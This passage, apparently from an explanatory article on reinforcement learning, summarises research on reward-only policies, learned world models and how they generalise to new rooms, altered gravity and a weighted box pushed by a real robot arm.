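Here d is the distance to the next point on a recorded route and θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the route. Calculating them requires the robot's position and heading, so the system needs some way to measure these even though the policy can do without a camera. Byrd and colleagues assume that a real robot would have one, and they have not yet tried the method on real hardware.

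The reward has to meet several other conditions:

- It must be informative nearly everywhere. A reward that arrives only at the target would leave the policy with nothing to go on. The original reward in the racing game was too sparse, so the researchers wrote a new one.
- It must mean the same as it did in training, and the actions and physics must also be the same. If a turn of the wheel had a different effect, the policy would draw the wrong conclusion from the next reward.
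- The situation must be simple enough to work out from single numbers. In the task with the moving point, the policy earned 99 per cent of the best possible reward in one dimension, 96 per cent in three and only 57 per cent in six. A policy that received the point's position still earned 99 per cent in six dimensions.

If no reward is available in the new setting, a second network can estimate it from the camera image. Byrd and colleagues tried this with the pole, using 100,000 examples. The policy scored 736, compared with 836 when it received the true reward. They also trained a network on the same number of images to estimate the five numbers that describe the state of the cart and pole. An ordinary policy given these estimates scored 189, no better than random pushes at 193. One number is easier to estimate than five, and small errors in the five can make the pole fall.

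The reward-only policy can also act as a temporary teacher. In the three-dimensional racing game, a new policy with a camera was trained to drive while the reward-only policy supplied the action it would have taken in each situation. The new policy drove almost perfectly after 70,000 steps, far sooner than one that learned from scratch, and then no longer needed the reward.

### How a learned model guides or trains a policy

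An agent can use a learned world model to compare actions just before it acts, or to train a policy on experience the model generates, as DayDreamer does (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

Suppose a robot's model predicts that each push moves a box 2 centimetres, and the target is 6 centimetres away. The robot plans three pushes. On carpet each push moves the box only 1 centimetre, so the box stops halfway. A model-free robot that had learned to push three times would leave it in the same place. The model becomes an advantage once the robot has seen the box move and corrected the predicted distance to 1 centimetre, because it can then plan six pushes without practising them. If the robot uses its model to train a policy instead, it also has to retrain the policy in the corrected model.

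A model that is good enough for one purpose may fail at another, even if the agent's reward, body and senses stay the same. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that had learned to play the video game Pong well with the help of a model. The researchers froze each model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. With four of the five models, the new policy scored more than 29 points lower than the original agent, in a game that ends when one side has 21. Some of the models made errors about the ball, which is only a few pixels but decides every point. The original agents had kept playing the real game while they learned, so their models did not have to replace it completely.

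### The same rules in another room

A model should be easiest to reuse when the agent moves to a new place where actions have the same effects. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, October 2026) tested this case with two model-based methods. Dyna-Q adds simulated steps to ordinary Q-learning, and TD-MPC plans three steps ahead in a compressed representation that it learns.

The agent lived in a building of four rooms, each 13 squares across. It could turn left, turn right or go forward one square if nothing was in the way. Each model trained in one room for 100,000 steps. The researchers then froze it and asked it to predict the result of every action from every free square, facing each of the four directions, in all four rooms. They repeated this with six random seeds for each method and each of three kinds of observation:

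- the agent's coordinates in the building and its direction
- its direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right
- all of these together

They measured how much worse the predictions became with

gap = log₁₀(error in the new place / average error in the training room)

A gap of 0 means the predictions are as good as in training, and a gap of 1 means the error is ten times as large.

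When the models were given coordinates, their prediction error grew in the new rooms, and it grew more the further the coordinates lay outside the training range. Predictions were much more stable when the models were given distances. The results with both inputs fell in between, so the models did not simply learn to ignore the coordinates when distances were available.

The rooms differed in layout as well as position, so Mesbah and Wu also moved an exact copy of the training room 26 or 39 squares along the building. The models that used coordinates still got worse, although every wall was in the same place relative to the agent and going forward still moved it one square. The training room took up only a twelfth of the 156-square coordinate range, so the network had never received a number like 44 and, unlike a person, could not readily treat going from square 44 to 45 as the same step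 as going from 5 to 6.

When the researchers instead kept the room in place and moved the obstacles, some errors were unavoidable because coordinates do not show where the obstacles are now.

TD-MPC did not reliably learn a code that ignores the position of the room, although it might have been expected to. Mesbah and Wu trained simple probes to read the agent's direction and its position within the room from the code. The probes did not always work in other rooms, and the code for the same spot and direction could change from room to room.

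The distance readings had an advantage because they do not change when a room moves, and Mesbah and Wu treat them as a best case. The researchers measured predictions one step ahead, so the results do not show how often an agent would have failed to reach its goal. The rules of motion never changed, so the errors came from how the models represented a place.

### New gravity and a heavier box

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, changed the physics. In one simulated task, the agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. It trained with strings of various lengths and gravity between 0.5 and 1.5 times Earth's. The tests included gravity as low as 0.1 times Earth's and as high as twice Earth's. In another task, a two-legged figure had to walk under altered gravity and with stronger or weaker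 motors. The table gives the range of scores, out of 1, across several versions of Dreamer, the method behind DayDreamer.

| Task | Physics within the training range | Physics outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a cup | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Walking | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.70 to 0.78 |

When the ball's physics was outside the training range, the version that works out the physics from its recent movements scored highest, at 0.37. A standard Dreamer trained on the same varied physics scored about 0.20. Two versions that received the true gravity and string length scored only 0.23 and 0.28. Röder and colleagues suggest that these two had fitted the training values too closely.

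The best version of the agent had learned something about physics. It summarised its recent movements in eight numbers, and when the researchers changed one of them, its model predicted that the ball would swing faster, as if gravity were stronger and the string shorter. But it mostly failed when the real gravity and string length were far outside the range it had trained on.

In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm to push a box to a marked position without turning it more than about 25 degrees. The arm's model predicts what two cameras will show after each possible movement, and the arm makes the movement whose predicted images are closest to those of the goal. The model learned from recorded movements and the planner uses no reward, so the experiment tests a model without the rest of reinforcement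 learning. The researchers hid a weight on one side of the box or put a cloth under half of its path. Either small change was enough to make a straight push turn the box.

| Condition on the real robot | Original model | After three practice attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 86.7% | Not tested |
| Hidden weight | 0% | 90% |
| Cloth under half the path | 3.3% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of 30 attempts that succeeded. In simulation, the hidden weight also cut the success rate of a policy with no world model from 96 per cent to 0, so having a model gave no protection at first. But the model could then be corrected. Suliga and colleagues did this by leaving the original unchanged and adding small networks that learned from the differences between predicted and actual images. The three practice attempts supplied only 24 moments of experience, with no rewards and no measurement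 of the weight. Suliga and colleagues did not try to adapt the policy that had no model, so it might have recovered quickly too.

The correction for lopsided boxes generalised poorly. In simulation, adapting to the hidden weight reduced the model's success rate with an ordinary box from 85 to 54 per cent. A correction learned in simulation failed completely on the real arm.

The researchers also trained a correction on the ordinary box and tested it on the weighted one. It removed about 95 per cent as much of the side camera's prediction error as the correction trained with the weight. But the arm succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts with it, compared with 72 per cent with the correction trained with the weight. Most of the error was unrelated to the weight, but the small part that was related determined whether the box went straight. Similarly, the ball in Pong can account for little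 of a model's prediction error but still determine where the paddle should go. A model can therefore predict nearly everything accurately and still be no help in new conditions if it is wrong about the one effect that the next action depends on.
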